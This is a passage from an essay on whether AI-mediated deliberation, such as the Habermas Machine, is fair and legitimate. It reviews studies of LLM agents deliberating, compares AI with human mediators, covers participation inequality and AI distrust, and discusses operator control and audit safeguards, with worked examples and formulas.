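Perhaps agents could at least conduct a good exchange on their users' behalf. Flechtner's benchmark study, *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch*, tests something like this with groups of five AI agents, using topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. It covered 12 topics, 11 set-ups of leading models from late 2025 and three conditions, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 1,980 runs. In one condition, the agents only answered a survey twice. In another, they were told only to deliberate. In the third, they were also told to give reasons, engage with others' arguments and avoid premature consensus. Discussions lasted two rounds.

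The discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of justification, respect and engagement, almost as high as the 2.98 for people in Europolis, a European deliberative poll.

The second measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, asks whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. Each participant rates some 20 to 40 considerations and ranks a few policies. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings correlate, then compare the two:

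$$\text{DRI}=1-\frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\bigl|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\bigr|$$

Here $C$ is a person's ratings of considerations, $P$ is their ranking of policies, $\rho$ is the correlation and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. If Leila and Martin have a correlation of −0.4 on both considerations and policies, their index is 1, the maximum, even though they disagree, because their conclusions differ as much as their reasons do. If their correlation is 0.6 on considerations but only 0.1 on policies, their index is 0.

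The index rose by an average of 0.099 in the human assemblies. It rose by 0.029 among agents given the fuller instruction, and the rise among agents given the bare instruction was not reliably different from zero. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner treats results for single topics as only suggestive.

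The agents also began much closer together than people do. The average distance between their survey answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 for humans, and mixing models from different companies raised it only to about 9.5. *Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026), which presents the same runs, describes as most striking the finding that discussion brought people closer together and moved the agents slightly further apart. The starting point seems more important than the direction, because both changes were small. The human groups' distance fell by about 6 per cent and the agents' rose by 4 to 6 per cent, so after deliberation the agents were still far more alike than the people. Flechtner reports that agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated parts of a view they already shared.

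Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, describe a related failure. When AI agents discuss an issue, they lose facts needed to understand it, and their positions become more uniform. The two studies differ on whether discussion narrows the agents' views, but both warn that agreement among agents doesn't show they have worked through a dispute.

Flechtner extends the criticism to the Habermas Machine, arguing that high ratings cannot show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the model found a phrase everyone could accept. That is correct, and giving participants the index's survey before and after mediation would help distinguish the two. Flechtner's argument that models may struggle to produce coherent rankings of their own is a weaker objection to the machine, because its reward model predicts other people's rankings and was trained on real ones.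 The views in a mediated session also come from five humans, so the sameness of AI agents is mainly a problem for systems that replace human participants.

A smaller test bears directly on representatives. Flechtner grouped real assembly members by their answers, turned each group's outlook into a written persona, and gave each of the five agents a different one. Over 60 runs on three topics, the agents began further apart than humans do, at 27.7. Discussion brought their ratings of considerations closer together, by 0.066, but left their policy rankings unchanged. In the human groups, agreement had risen on both, and more on policies. Flechtner infers that models tend to fit their values to their policies. A simpler explanation may be that the instructions told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in the survey and the discussion, which left an agent that obeyed them little room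 to be persuaded.

Any AI representative faces the same difficulty. Suppose Leila's agent reads in another agent's opinion that the surgery is hiring two doctors. If it sticks to the view in her notes, it hasn't responded to the point, but if it moves the flats up her ranking, it has changed her position without her judgment. The agent could instead ask her whether two more doctors would change her mind, and leave her ranking alone until she replies. This would take some of the attention that delegation was supposed to save, so the agent should ask only about claims that might alter her ranking. It could then pass her answer to Martin.

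## Is AI mediation fairer than human mediation or open discussion?

A town council can hold a public meeting, pay someone to mediate or use a machine, and each of these treats some residents better than others. The Habermas Machine can predict a participant's preferences wrongly, leave out an unusual point, and keep people from answering one another. It falls short of a perfect exchange among equals, but the council cannot choose a perfect exchange, and the machine may still be the most equal option available.

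In 1997 Estlund built this kind of comparison into his theory by asking whether a procedure was the best among those that do better than random. This comparison matters less in Peter's theory. If a procedure denies people a fair chance to take part, its decisions don't become legitimate because the alternative is worse, though that may still be a reason to prefer the procedure.

AI mediation is hard to compare with human mediation or open discussion because researchers have mostly measured different things for AI mediators than for live groups. In live groups, they have recorded who talks and whose views others take up, which is evidence of actual fairness, meaning how a procedure treats people. With AI mediators, they have often asked whether people like the results or trust the process, which is at best evidence of perceived fairness.

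### Who speaks when people meet

The political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young doubted that open discussion treats people as equals. According to Scudder (2015), they objected that a rule admitting only rational argument looks neutral but favours people who already have power, including white men, over those who make their case through emotion or rhetoric. Sanders also proposed the simpler standard that participation is unequal if some kinds of people routinely speak more than others.

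Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, applied that standard to 470 people in 94 groups of five. Each group discussed which rule for redistributing money its members were about to earn would be most just for society at large, and then chose one. The researchers varied the number of women in each group and rolled dice to decide whether the group needed a majority or a unanimous vote. If everyone spoke equally, each person would do 20 per cent of the talking.

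| Women in the group | Majority rule: average man | Majority rule: average woman | Unanimity: average man | Unanimity: average woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

In an average discussion of about 25 minutes, the only woman in a group that decided by majority rule spoke for three and a quarter minutes, while each man spoke for nearly five and a half. Women's views on redistribution did not explain the gap, and women did not seem to be speaking less because someone else had already made their point.

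People who talked more also gained more standing. Afterwards, each participant privately named the most influential member of the group. In the researchers' model, an extra tenth of the talking time multiplied the number of votes a person could expect by about

$$e^{5.80\times 0.10}\approx 1.8$$

Some of this may be due to traits that make people both talkative and persuasive, although the model controlled for how confident they had felt about speaking.

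The voting rule made a large difference to how much people spoke. When a decision had to be unanimous, a lone woman spoke almost as much as the men, probably because the group could not decide without her. But unanimity also helped a lone man among four women, who did 29 per cent of the talking. A council could therefore make a meeting more equal without any software by choosing the voting rule to suit the mix of men and women.

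The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Anchorage Daily News' *Speaking while female and at a disadvantage* (2016) reports research on school boards which found that outnumbered women spoke less than their share 88 per cent of the time, while outnumbered men had no such disadvantage.

Requiring unanimity seems to do less to reduce racial inequality. Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg (2025), in *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups*, analysed 407 six-person mock juries that had to agree on how much a company should pay for harming someone. People of colour spoke less than white jurors and mentioned their own preferred penalty less often, even when they were not the only person of colour on the jury. When jurors disagreed with their group, the others discussed white dissenters' preferences more, so the groups also failed the test of equal hearing.

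This could affect what a jury considers, because people of colour privately favoured penalties about $2 million higher and, when they spoke, referred more to fairness and to the harm companies had done. The recordings date from 1999 to 2001 and 86 per cent of the jurors were white, so the study cannot show whether the gap is as wide today or what happens in more mixed groups. Elder and colleagues think the gap probably persists, citing recent evidence that Black Americans hold back their views when a white interviewer questions them.

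Class clearly affects who attends. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and tend to leave out shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. A night cleaner with no bus home would struggle to attend an evening meeting, however fairly it was chaired. Elder and colleagues cite a study of planning meetings in Massachusetts in which white people were 80 per cent of the adult population but 95 per cent of those who spoke, and homeowners were also over-represented.

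Participation is more equal in some discussions than in others. Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues (2021) studied more than 1,600 people in hundreds of online sessions and found no significant overall difference between how much men and women participated, although non-white and older participants contributed less. So even if an AI mediator improves on a badly run public meeting, it might not improve on a well-designed online forum.

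The Habermas Machine removes several of these inequalities by design. Everyone has the same five minutes and 200 words, nobody can interrupt, and participants cannot see who wrote what. This makes opportunities substantially more equal, but it doesn't guarantee equal results. Some people find writing harder than talking, and the model may represent some people's views less well than others'. The 2024 study measured how much weight the group statements gave to minority opinions, but this doesn't show whether women or people with little schooling had less influence than others who held the same opinion.

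The study also did not compare the machine with open discussion, since even the participants without a mediator could not reply to one another. When asked at a public talk whether the system supports deliberation, its co-creator Michael Henry Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining AI with conventional discussion, according to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025).

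### The contest with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared an AI mediator directly with human mediators. They recruited 439 people for 75 groups, usually of six. In each group, one randomly chosen member mediated and could earn a bonus. In each round, the other members read one statement from the human mediator and one from the AI.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. After accounting for repeated judgments by the same people and groups, the estimate was 57.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 53.5 to 61.4). Participants also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements and thought them better argued. The odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great for agreement and 1.54 for quality.

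The machine's statements were longer than the humans' (126 words to 105), and length affected all of the participants' judgments. Tessler and colleagues report that, after controlling for length, people still agreed more with the machine's statements. They don't claim the same for the rankings or the quality ratings, so some of the machine's lead on those measures may be due to its longer statements.

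A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions also rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view. They also thought them less likely to express the writer's own opinion, which matters for fairness because a human mediator who cares about the issue can slant a draft. But their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising.

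Tessler and colleagues say in their summary that outside judges rated the machine's statements higher on several qualities, including perceived fairness. The detailed results support a narrower claim, that the machine's statements looked less like one person's opinion. The judges did not favour either side on whether a statement summed up the opinions fairly, which was the question closest to procedural fairness. That doesn't prove the two were equally fair, because the ratings may have been too imprecise to show a modest difference.

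The human mediators were also at a disadvantage. They were ordinary participants doing an unfamiliar task, and Tessler and colleagues call them "nonprofessional". The machine was trained for the task and could choose among many drafts. The comparison might be fairer if a trained mediator wrote several drafts and participants voted on them.

The human mediators also had to work the way the machine did. They could not question anybody, explain one person's worry to another or notice that someone had gone quiet. There was no critique round either, so a mediator who had misunderstood an objection never found out. In the main experiments, critiques improved the machine's statements, and they might have improved the humans' by more or by less. The experiment therefore shows that the machine writes better statements than amateurs working from the same short texts, but not that it mediates better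 than a professional.

Some human moderators do not draft text for the group. In Deliberative Polling, Fishkin's format, moderators encourage everyone to talk but must not express opinions, rephrase what people say or push for consensus. A moderator who drafted group statements, as the Habermas Machine does, would break these rules. A council comparing AI with human mediation therefore has to decide first whether it wants a mediator to write the group's text or to make sure that everyone can speak.

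### Why a popular text is not proof of fairness

Suppose a council clerk threw away five residents' opinions on housing unread and wrote an elegant paragraph that all five preferred to a neighbour's honest summary. They would have had no say in the text, even though they liked it. People's preference for a text can tell us something about its content and style, but very little about how the writer treated the people whose views it is meant to represent.

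In a 2022 experiment, Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some people's opinions, which lowered those people's ratings by only about half a point. If complete exclusion lowers ratings so little, people whose opinions the system represents less well than others' may not give noticeably lower ratings.

An average can also hide differences in satisfaction between groups. In an invented example, if men preferred the machine's statements 66 per cent of the time and women 46 per cent, a study with equal numbers of each would report 56 per cent overall. A test of fairness therefore needs separate results for each group of participants.

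Enríquez and colleagues add that what users enjoy can conflict with good deliberation, because people may prefer validation and agreement to challenge and productive disagreement. Users might therefore rate a mediator highly because it never made them uncomfortable. The researchers want developers to judge AI mediators by whether they support informed and representative discussion.

Researchers could learn more about fairness by asking participants how a statement misrepresented their view, then comparing the answers for machine and human mediators. If the machine made fewer mistakes overall but more mistakes about the views of people with little schooling, a council would have to weigh overall accuracy against equality, a trade-off that preference votes would not reveal.

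### Software that runs the meeting

Stanford University's Online Deliberation Platform allocates speaking time but doesn't draft anything for the group, so it falls outside AI-mediated deliberation as defined earlier. It is still an important alternative because it keeps people talking to one another. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe how it works. Groups of about 8 to 15 people meet by video and follow an agenda with arguments that the organisers have checked for balance. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue, and the software limits how long each person can talk. The group decides procedural matters, such as when to move on, by anonymous poll. Human supervisors deal with abuse and other problems that participants report or the software flags.

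The platform also prompts quiet people privately, which a human moderator can rarely do without drawing attention to them. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) describes prompts that appear when someone has not taken part for three minutes. One version addresses the person by name, another asks what an opponent might say, and a third suggests the argument the group seems to have discussed least. The platform typically withholds about 15 per cent of these prompts at random, so researchers can compare people who received one with similar people who did not. Random withholding is a good way to measure whether an intervention makes participation more equal, and AI mediators could adopt it.

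In early tests, the developers tried a weighted queue that made participation slightly more equal. Participants could not easily see how it worked, and the developers chose a simple, transparent queue instead. A visible rule also contributes to fairness, because anyone can check that nobody has jumped ahead and object if someone does. Peter's demand for public standards supports the developers' choice, though a strict reading of equal say supports the weighted queue.

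More than 30,000 people used the Stanford platform between 2018 and 2025, and two randomised trials have compared it with in-person meetings. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues describe the Finnish trial, in which 671 people discussed drug policy and fuel taxes. One group met face to face and another met on Zoom, both with human moderators, while a third used the Stanford platform with automated moderation. Opinions moved in the same direction in all three groups, by only slightly different amounts.

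Gelauff and colleagues report that a 2025 trial in Nepal mostly supported this finding under harder technical conditions. In that trial, 268 people discussed agricultural policy on an audio-only version of the platform. Both trials dealt with real public issues, and random assignment makes them much better evidence than a comparison of unrelated events. The trials suggest that replacing the moderator with software has little effect on participants' final opinions.

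However, similar changes of opinion do not show that people had an equal voice, because opinions might also shift in the same way if confident speakers dominated every kind of meeting to the same extent. The developers' evaluation of a Japanese exercise, which addresses equality more directly, found preliminary evidence that men and women participated more equally on the platform than in person. Participation was also fairly even across income and education levels. But the evaluation compared the platform with an earlier meeting on a similar topic and did not randomly assign people to the two, so other differences between the events may explain the result.

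Automated moderation has its clearest advantage when a consultation is too large for human moderators. In December 2022, 7,863 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual worlds on an automatically moderated platform. They met in 890 small groups and spoke 19 languages, and finding a trained moderator for each meeting would have been very expensive. Without software, a consultation of that size may have to go unmoderated or not happen at all.

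AI can also add arguments to a discussion. In an experiment reported in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot did so even when participants knew it was an AI. This could help a group notice an unrepresented concern, but hearing the cleaner's argument from a bot is different from hearing it from the cleaner. The group could also have more arguments without more people speaking.

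People can overrate or underrate a moderator. Participants in Parisi and colleagues' experiments praised AI facilitators for being inclusive, but the transcripts did not support this. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) found that more moderation made people think a procedure was less fair and the resulting policy less legitimate. Someone a moderator interrupts may well feel unfairly treated, even if the interruption gives a quieter person a turn.

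### Who would agree to take part?

A mediator can treat people equally only if they take part. Most experiments on AI mediation cannot show who would stay away, because their participants have already agreed to join a study. Li and colleagues, for example, paid participants $20 an hour and a $2 bonus for an experiment on AI-guided reflection. Residents choosing whether to spend an evening on a council consultation may decide differently, particularly if they dislike AI.

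In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) studied the earlier decision about whether to take part. In February 2025, they surveyed 1,850 people who matched the German adult population in age, gender, region and education. Each person read six descriptions of tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly chose three of the tasks to describe as done by AI and described the other three as done by humans. After each description, people said how interested they would be in taking part and what quality of discussion they expected, including whether it would be fair and whether people like them would be heard.

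| Response | When humans did the task | When AI did the task |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected good quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this difference an "AI penalty". Its likely cause is distrust. Of the 761 people who had firmly rejected at least one AI-run session, 45 per cent explained that they distrusted or feared AI, and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with humans. (A language model sorted their answers.)

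The survey measured expectations, and none of the respondents had tried an AI mediator. It therefore cannot show that AI-run deliberation is less fair, or that people would still think so after taking part. But expectations still matter, because people who decline an invitation miss the experience that might change their minds.

The effect also varies widely between people. On a seven-point scale, AI reduced willingness to take part by about 0.3 points on average, and each extra point of worry about AI's risks increased that reduction by 0.13. The reduction would therefore be about 0.56 points for someone two points more worried than average, and only 0.04 for someone two points less worried. General attitudes to technology made no difference, so the reluctance seems to be specific to AI.

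Suppose a council invites 1,000 residents, half of whom worry about AI. With human mediators, 47 per cent of each group would come. With an AI mediator, 47 per cent of the unworried would still come, but only 33 per cent of the worried. The worried would then make up 41 per cent of participants (165 of 400) instead of half. If the subject were surveillance cameras or automated benefit decisions, the people most likely to object would be under-represented from the start.

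The council might not notice that its assembly had too few people who distrust AI. Organisers usually balance an assembly by characteristics such as age, gender and region. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that the new divide over AI does not follow education or social background, so an assembly could match the population on all of these characteristics and still have this gap. Organisers could check and correct for it by including a question about AI on the recruitment form.

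Other formats lose people too. The organisers of the Finnish trial drew a sample of 30,000 and ended up with 671 participants. Online meetings spare people the journey and may suit carers better, but Gelauff and colleagues warn that they can exclude people who lack digital skills or a quiet room. An AI mediator that lets people such as night cleaners contribute when they are free might bring in more people than it puts off. The German survey doesn't show whether it would, because its respondents did not choose between an AI-run consultation and a public meeting they couldn't attend.

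A council could offer residents who distrust AI a table with a human mediator. It would then have to combine that table's statement with those the AI had written for the other tables. If the council used the AI for this too, an AI would still write the final text for the residents who had asked for a human.

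## Who controls the mediator, and could every reasonable participant accept it?

A resident who asks for a human mediator may distrust software in general or whoever set up this software. If her distrust is reasonable, it matters for legitimacy, because a procedure passes Estlund's test of qualified acceptability only if its justification is acceptable to every qualified point of view.

### Choices made before anyone speaks

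Other people choose the question and decide what will count as a good answer before a participant types an opinion. In the 2024 study, DeepMind's researchers made these choices, partly using a language model.

| Choice | What the researchers did | What a council could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Wrote 175 examples and had a model generate 10,000 more | Let residents propose questions and vote on them |
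| Filter | Reviewed the questions and kept about 5,500 | Publish its criteria and the questions it rejected |
| Training data | Used ratings and rankings from 2,473 earlier volunteers | Test the system on local residents before relying on it |
| Objective | Trained the system to win endorsement | Ask for a statement of what remains in dispute |
| Aggregation rule | Chose the Schulze method with equal votes | Let residents choose the rule |

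Palomo Hernández objects most strongly to how the researchers set the agenda. He cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that only the members of a democratic association may decide its agenda. In the study, the researchers supplied example questions and a model added more. One example question was whether horoscopes are good for people to read, and Palomo Hernández asks why the list included that and not, say, the regulation of large technology companies. Another was about "further" increasing corporate taxes, which may suggest that they have already gone up a lot. A model that extends such a list will tend to repeat past debates, but a community may want to reopen a question that everyone else considers settled.

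He also criticises the filter that removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. He found no published definition of "offensive" and no account of how the researchers applied it. The researchers therefore decided what people could debate. For example, a question about whether to house asylum seekers in the new flats might well draw offensive comments, but it might also be the one residents most need to settle.

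These criticisms matter less for an experiment whose results were not binding, and researchers have a duty to protect their volunteers. DeepMind has also published the deliberation questions. Palomo Hernández concedes that generating questions is not really part of the machine, and that participants could choose the topics themselves. His complaint is a good reason not to let an operator set the agenda, but it doesn't count against AI mediation itself. Human officials can also write loaded questions, such as "How should we build on the edge of town?", which assumes that something should be built there.

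Letting participants choose the objective is harder, because the researchers built it into the training. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that a statement of common ground could set out what a group agrees on and what it still disputes. Residents who wanted that would need to change the instructions, and perhaps retrain the system, which drafts and ranks statements to win participants' endorsement.

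### The case for refusing

Suppose residents have chosen the question themselves. One of them could still reject the procedure with the following argument:

1. The council may enforce the policy on me only if I could reasonably accept the justification for its procedure.
2. Its justification is that the group statement comes fairly from what we all wrote.
3. Nobody outside the company can check this, and even its engineers cannot fully explain why the model chose one phrase over another.
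4. The company has interests of its own, and I have no say in how it builds or changes the model.
5. I can therefore reasonably refuse to take the justification on trust.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept much of the third step, writing that the opacity and unpredictability of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what they produce. Palomo Hernández addresses the fourth by asking why Google, which owns DeepMind, would care about deliberative democracy. He suggests that an appealing use of AI may make the public less inclined to demand regulation. He has no evidence that this motive affected the design, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to assume that it didn't.

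Estlund's framework doesn't require such evidence. The doubter who opposed extra votes for graduates could not identify the graduates' hidden prejudices either, and Estlund still thought the suspicion reasonable. How reasonable suspicion is here depends on the subject being discussed. Google has a large interest in what a citizens' assembly says about regulating AI, but little obvious interest in whether a town builds flats.

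Opacity and private ownership are separate problems, and a council could solve the second without solving the first. If it ran an openly available model on its own computers, no company could secretly alter the system, but nobody could fully explain the model's drafts. The council would also have a stake in the outcome, since it may already want the flats. A private mediation firm's owner has interests too, but the firm sends a person whom residents can question.

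The resident's argument is strongest if the council adopts the group statement because the machine produced it. If residents approve the text in a vote they can check, the council can cite the vote as its justification instead. The argument then depends on how much power a drafter keeps when other people make the final decision.

### Does drafting amount to rule by experts?

The case for an AI mediator can sound like the case for rule by experts. The argument is that some statements express a group's common ground better than others, that the machine is better than most people at finding them, and that the machine should therefore write the text. Estlund could accept the first two claims and still ask what gives the machine the authority to write it.

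The mediator's designers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, say it is not in charge. It has no vote, and they describe its statements as proposals that people can criticise, refine and reject. They also say the system is not meant to produce binding policies by itself. On this view, a mediator that only makes suggestions does not rule the participants, just as a doctor who recommends a treatment does not rule the patient.

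But a drafter without a vote can have great power if it alone decides what people vote on. Suppose five residents would ideally like 40, 60, 100, 150 and 200 new flats, and each prefers whichever option is closer to her ideal. If a majority rejects the mediator's proposal, the town builds nothing. A proposal of 190 passes by three votes to two, because the residents who want 100, 150 and 200 all prefer it to building nothing. Yet a proposal of 100 would have beaten 190, also by three to two. A mediator biased towards building could therefore get the town to approve almost twice as many flats as the middle resident wants.

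A right to reject the text therefore protects residents less than it seems to. They also need a right to propose their own, which the Habermas Machine's protocol doesn't give them.

Estlund's argument does not apply exactly here, because he objects to claims that some citizens are wiser than others, and a machine is not a citizen. But the machine's standard for a good statement comes from the researchers who chose its objective and the volunteers, few of them over 65, whose ratings trained it. Letting the machine control the options gives those people's judgment extra weight, and an older resident could reasonably suspect that they share a bias nobody has measured.

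A council can defend the machine as quick and cheap without relying on any claim about wisdom. People with very different views could accept that reason. It justifies asking the machine for drafts, but not stopping residents from submitting their own.

### Human facilitators are opaque too

A defender of AI mediation can reply that nobody can observe how a human facilitator makes decisions either. A facilitator may favour the speakers she likes without noticing. If someone asks why she left out a point, she may sincerely give a reason that isn't the real one.

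The reply is right about opacity, and in one respect an AI mediator is easier to examine than a human one. A tester can delete one opinion and run the system again to see what changes, but can't do the same with a human mediator, who would remember the deleted opinion. Asking the model to explain itself is less useful, because its explanation is also generated text and may not describe how it produced the draft.

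Residents can challenge a human facilitator in the room, complain to her employer and ask for somebody else. Testing an AI mediator requires access that its operator can refuse, and the operator may change the model between consultations.

Replacing a mediator is also harder when one model serves every group. The model tends to make the same errors in each group, so comparing groups wouldn't reveal them. The council could switch to another company's model, but only if someone noticed the problem.

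Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest a mixed arrangement in which a human facilitator asks the machine for a draft and edits it before the group sees it. Residents could then question the facilitator and, if necessary, dismiss her. She could explain her edits, but not why the machine wrote the draft as it did. If she approved whatever it wrote, she would add little beyond being nominally responsible for the text.

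### What safeguards would show

Zaghouani proposes links between clauses and opinions, each with a level of confidence. A resident could use them to ask which clauses her opinion had influenced, or why a clause was there. In an invented example, 200 people discuss transport, and 12 of them want vehicles that wheelchair users can board. The draft mentions only "inclusive design". The system's scores show that the draft covers their view poorly, and one of the 12 gets the clause rewritten.

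Such links would help residents spot claims that no participant made, but a clause could reverse somebody's opinion and still score as very similar to it. Detailed links could also reveal who said what, which Zaghouani warns may discourage candour. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Zaghouani estimates that computing would cost about $8 for a consultation of 500 people and $800 for one of 50,000, although human review of the larger consultation would take more than a day.

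Zaghouani would also give independent auditors access to the system's logs, so they could check whether the operator had followed its own rules. Under the proposal, every clause must have a source, each minority cluster of opinion must receive a minimum of coverage, and each challenge must get an answer within four hours. But logs kept by the operator cannot show everything it left out, so auditors should also be able to run the model themselves on opinions they have written.

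A third safeguard lets the public choose how the system picks a winner. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the aggregation rule a transparent lever, and Zaghouani makes the choice more explicit by scoring each draft as

$$\alpha E+\beta C+\gamma D-\delta R$$

where $E$ is predicted endorsement, $C$ is coverage of the main clusters of opinion, $D$ is coverage of minorities, and $R$ measures how far the draft leaves out important criticisms. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ add up to 1. With invented scores, two drafts might compare as follows:

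| Draft | $E$ | $C$ | $D$ | $R$ | Total if $\alpha$ is 0.7 and the rest 0.1 | Total if all weights are 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the winner. Zaghouani proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on a permitted range for each weight before the deliberation starts, when nobody knows which draft the weights will favour. This would give participants a say in a value judgment, but it would not show that the scores are accurate. In earlier experiments, the choice of rule made little difference to how people rated the results.

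The fourth safeguard is a right to refuse. In Zaghouani's proposal, facilitators can veto a text if they record their reasons, and participants can force the group to reconsider it if a set share of them, for instance 20 per cent, object. In the transport example 40 people would have to object, so the twelve who want accessible vehicles could not force a reconsideration alone. The whole group votes on the final text, with a minimum turnout. If residents could also choose a human mediator at no extra trouble and few did, the council would learn that most people accept the machine, but not whether the few who refused had a reasonable objection. Estlund's test depends on whether they did, and the policy would bind them either way.

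### Merging statements in stages

Another safeguard is to make the machine's task small enough for people to check. The scheme of 100 virtual tables is meant to do this by grouping the tables into ten clusters, so that the machine never merges more than ten texts at a time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues take the idea from research on supervising AI in tasks too large for a person to review. In a 2021 experiment, a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time summarised whole books by summarising short passages and then combining the summaries.

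Residents would have much less to read. At the average lengths in the 2024 study, a thousand opinions come to 65,000 words. To follow her own opinion to the final text, a resident would need to read only ten opinions, ten table statements and ten cluster statements, or about 3,200 words, and she could see at which stage her point disappeared.

The point could still disappear under staged merging, and small choices could decide whether it does. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents share a concern, everyone sits at a random table, and the machine includes a point in a statement only if it appears in at least three of the ten texts being merged. The concern then appears in about seven of the 100 table statements and almost never reaches the final text. If two texts out of ten are enough, it appears in about 26 table statements and almost always reaches the final text. A real model would have no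 fixed threshold, but its general tendency to include uncommon points would have a similar effect.

Seating can also determine whether a concern survives. Under the stricter threshold, if the 100 residents filled ten tables of their own and each table went to a different cluster, their concern would disappear at the second stage. If nine of those tables went to three clusters, three in each, it would survive to the end. Whoever assigns the tables has a power much like drawing electoral boundaries, so the council should assign them by public lottery.

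### How much control have participants been given?

These safeguards offer little protection if the operator can withdraw them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes Democracy Levels, from 0 to 5, to describe how much power an operator has given up. The idea comes partly from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The last column applies the levels to an AI mediator's aggregation rule.

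| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the operator decides alone | The company picks the rule |
| 1 | Informs the operator | A residents' panel gives advice, which the company interprets |
| 2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect unless the operator vetoes or amends it by a procedure fixed beforehand | The panel picks a rule, and the company can refuse only on published grounds |
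| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must use the panel's rule if it is feasible |
| 4 | Starts automatically under set conditions and binds the operator | Each new version of the model triggers a new panel |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Residents' bodies control the whole arrangement |

By these definitions, the rules of the 2024 study were at level 0, as one would expect in an experiment. A council that used the same system for real policy would have less justification for staying at level 0. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for giving up control is stronger when a decision substantially affects people who cannot easily opt out, and a housing policy clearly does.

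The levels measure power, and a process can be powerful without treating people equally. Meta's Oversight Board makes regular binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but Meta did not design the board to represent its users. The company's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only inform its decisions, so they are at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge processes separately on qualities such as representation, accountability and legibility (whether outsiders can understand and verify what happened). They warn that giving a poor process a high level of power can be risky, because it may bind everybody to a bad decision.

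Level 1 also makes it easy for an institution to claim legitimacy, because it can choose the question, interpret the answers as it likes and present its decision as the public's. Alvaro Oleart and Palomo Hernández worry that institutions use citizens' panels to legitimise themselves in this way, and that AI makes such exercises easier to stage while politics is treated as a technical problem. Zaghouani draws on their work to warn that transparency can be just for show if an institution adds buttons for challenging a text but doesn't respond to the challenges. Proposed remedies include contracts that limit how an institution may use the results, and surveys of departing participants about whether anyone dealt with their objections. Zaghouani concludes that nobody should use such a system where participants have no real influence over the outcome.

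### When a company consults the public about its own product

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and a non-profit partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a language model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible responses against a written list of principles, the "constitution". Anthropic employees had written the existing list. The case is useful because the operator had an obvious stake in the result and published an unusually full record, though it was not AI-mediated deliberation, since the exercise used Polis and people did the drafting. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Collective Constitutional AI*, and Anthropic's October 2023 report of the same name lists the team's judgment calls.

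| Step | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Both organisations, using a survey company | 1,002 adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region |
| Opening statements | The joint team | 21 examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution |
| Moderation | The Collective Intelligence Project alone, by criteria agreed with Anthropic | 275 statements remained, after participants had submitted 1,127 |
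| Selection | Participants' votes, with a cut-off set by the team | 95 ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution |
| Merging and rewording | The joint team, by hand | Principles in the format that Anthropic's training method used |
| Training | Anthropic | A research model, which the team compared with one trained on the company's own principles |

Participants had real influence at only one of these steps, the vote, and even there the length of Anthropic's constitution determined how many of their ideas would fit. The team matched that length because it knew the training worked with a constitution that long and wanted a fair comparison. Recruitment also excluded anyone who had not recently discussed and read about generative AI, because pilot participants had been confused. Many people affected by AI would have failed that screening.

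The moderators removed statements that the team considered irrelevant or technically infeasible. One rejected statement would have barred people with criminal records from using AI, and another would have had the AI report illegal activity. The public could help decide how the chatbot should answer, but not who could use it.

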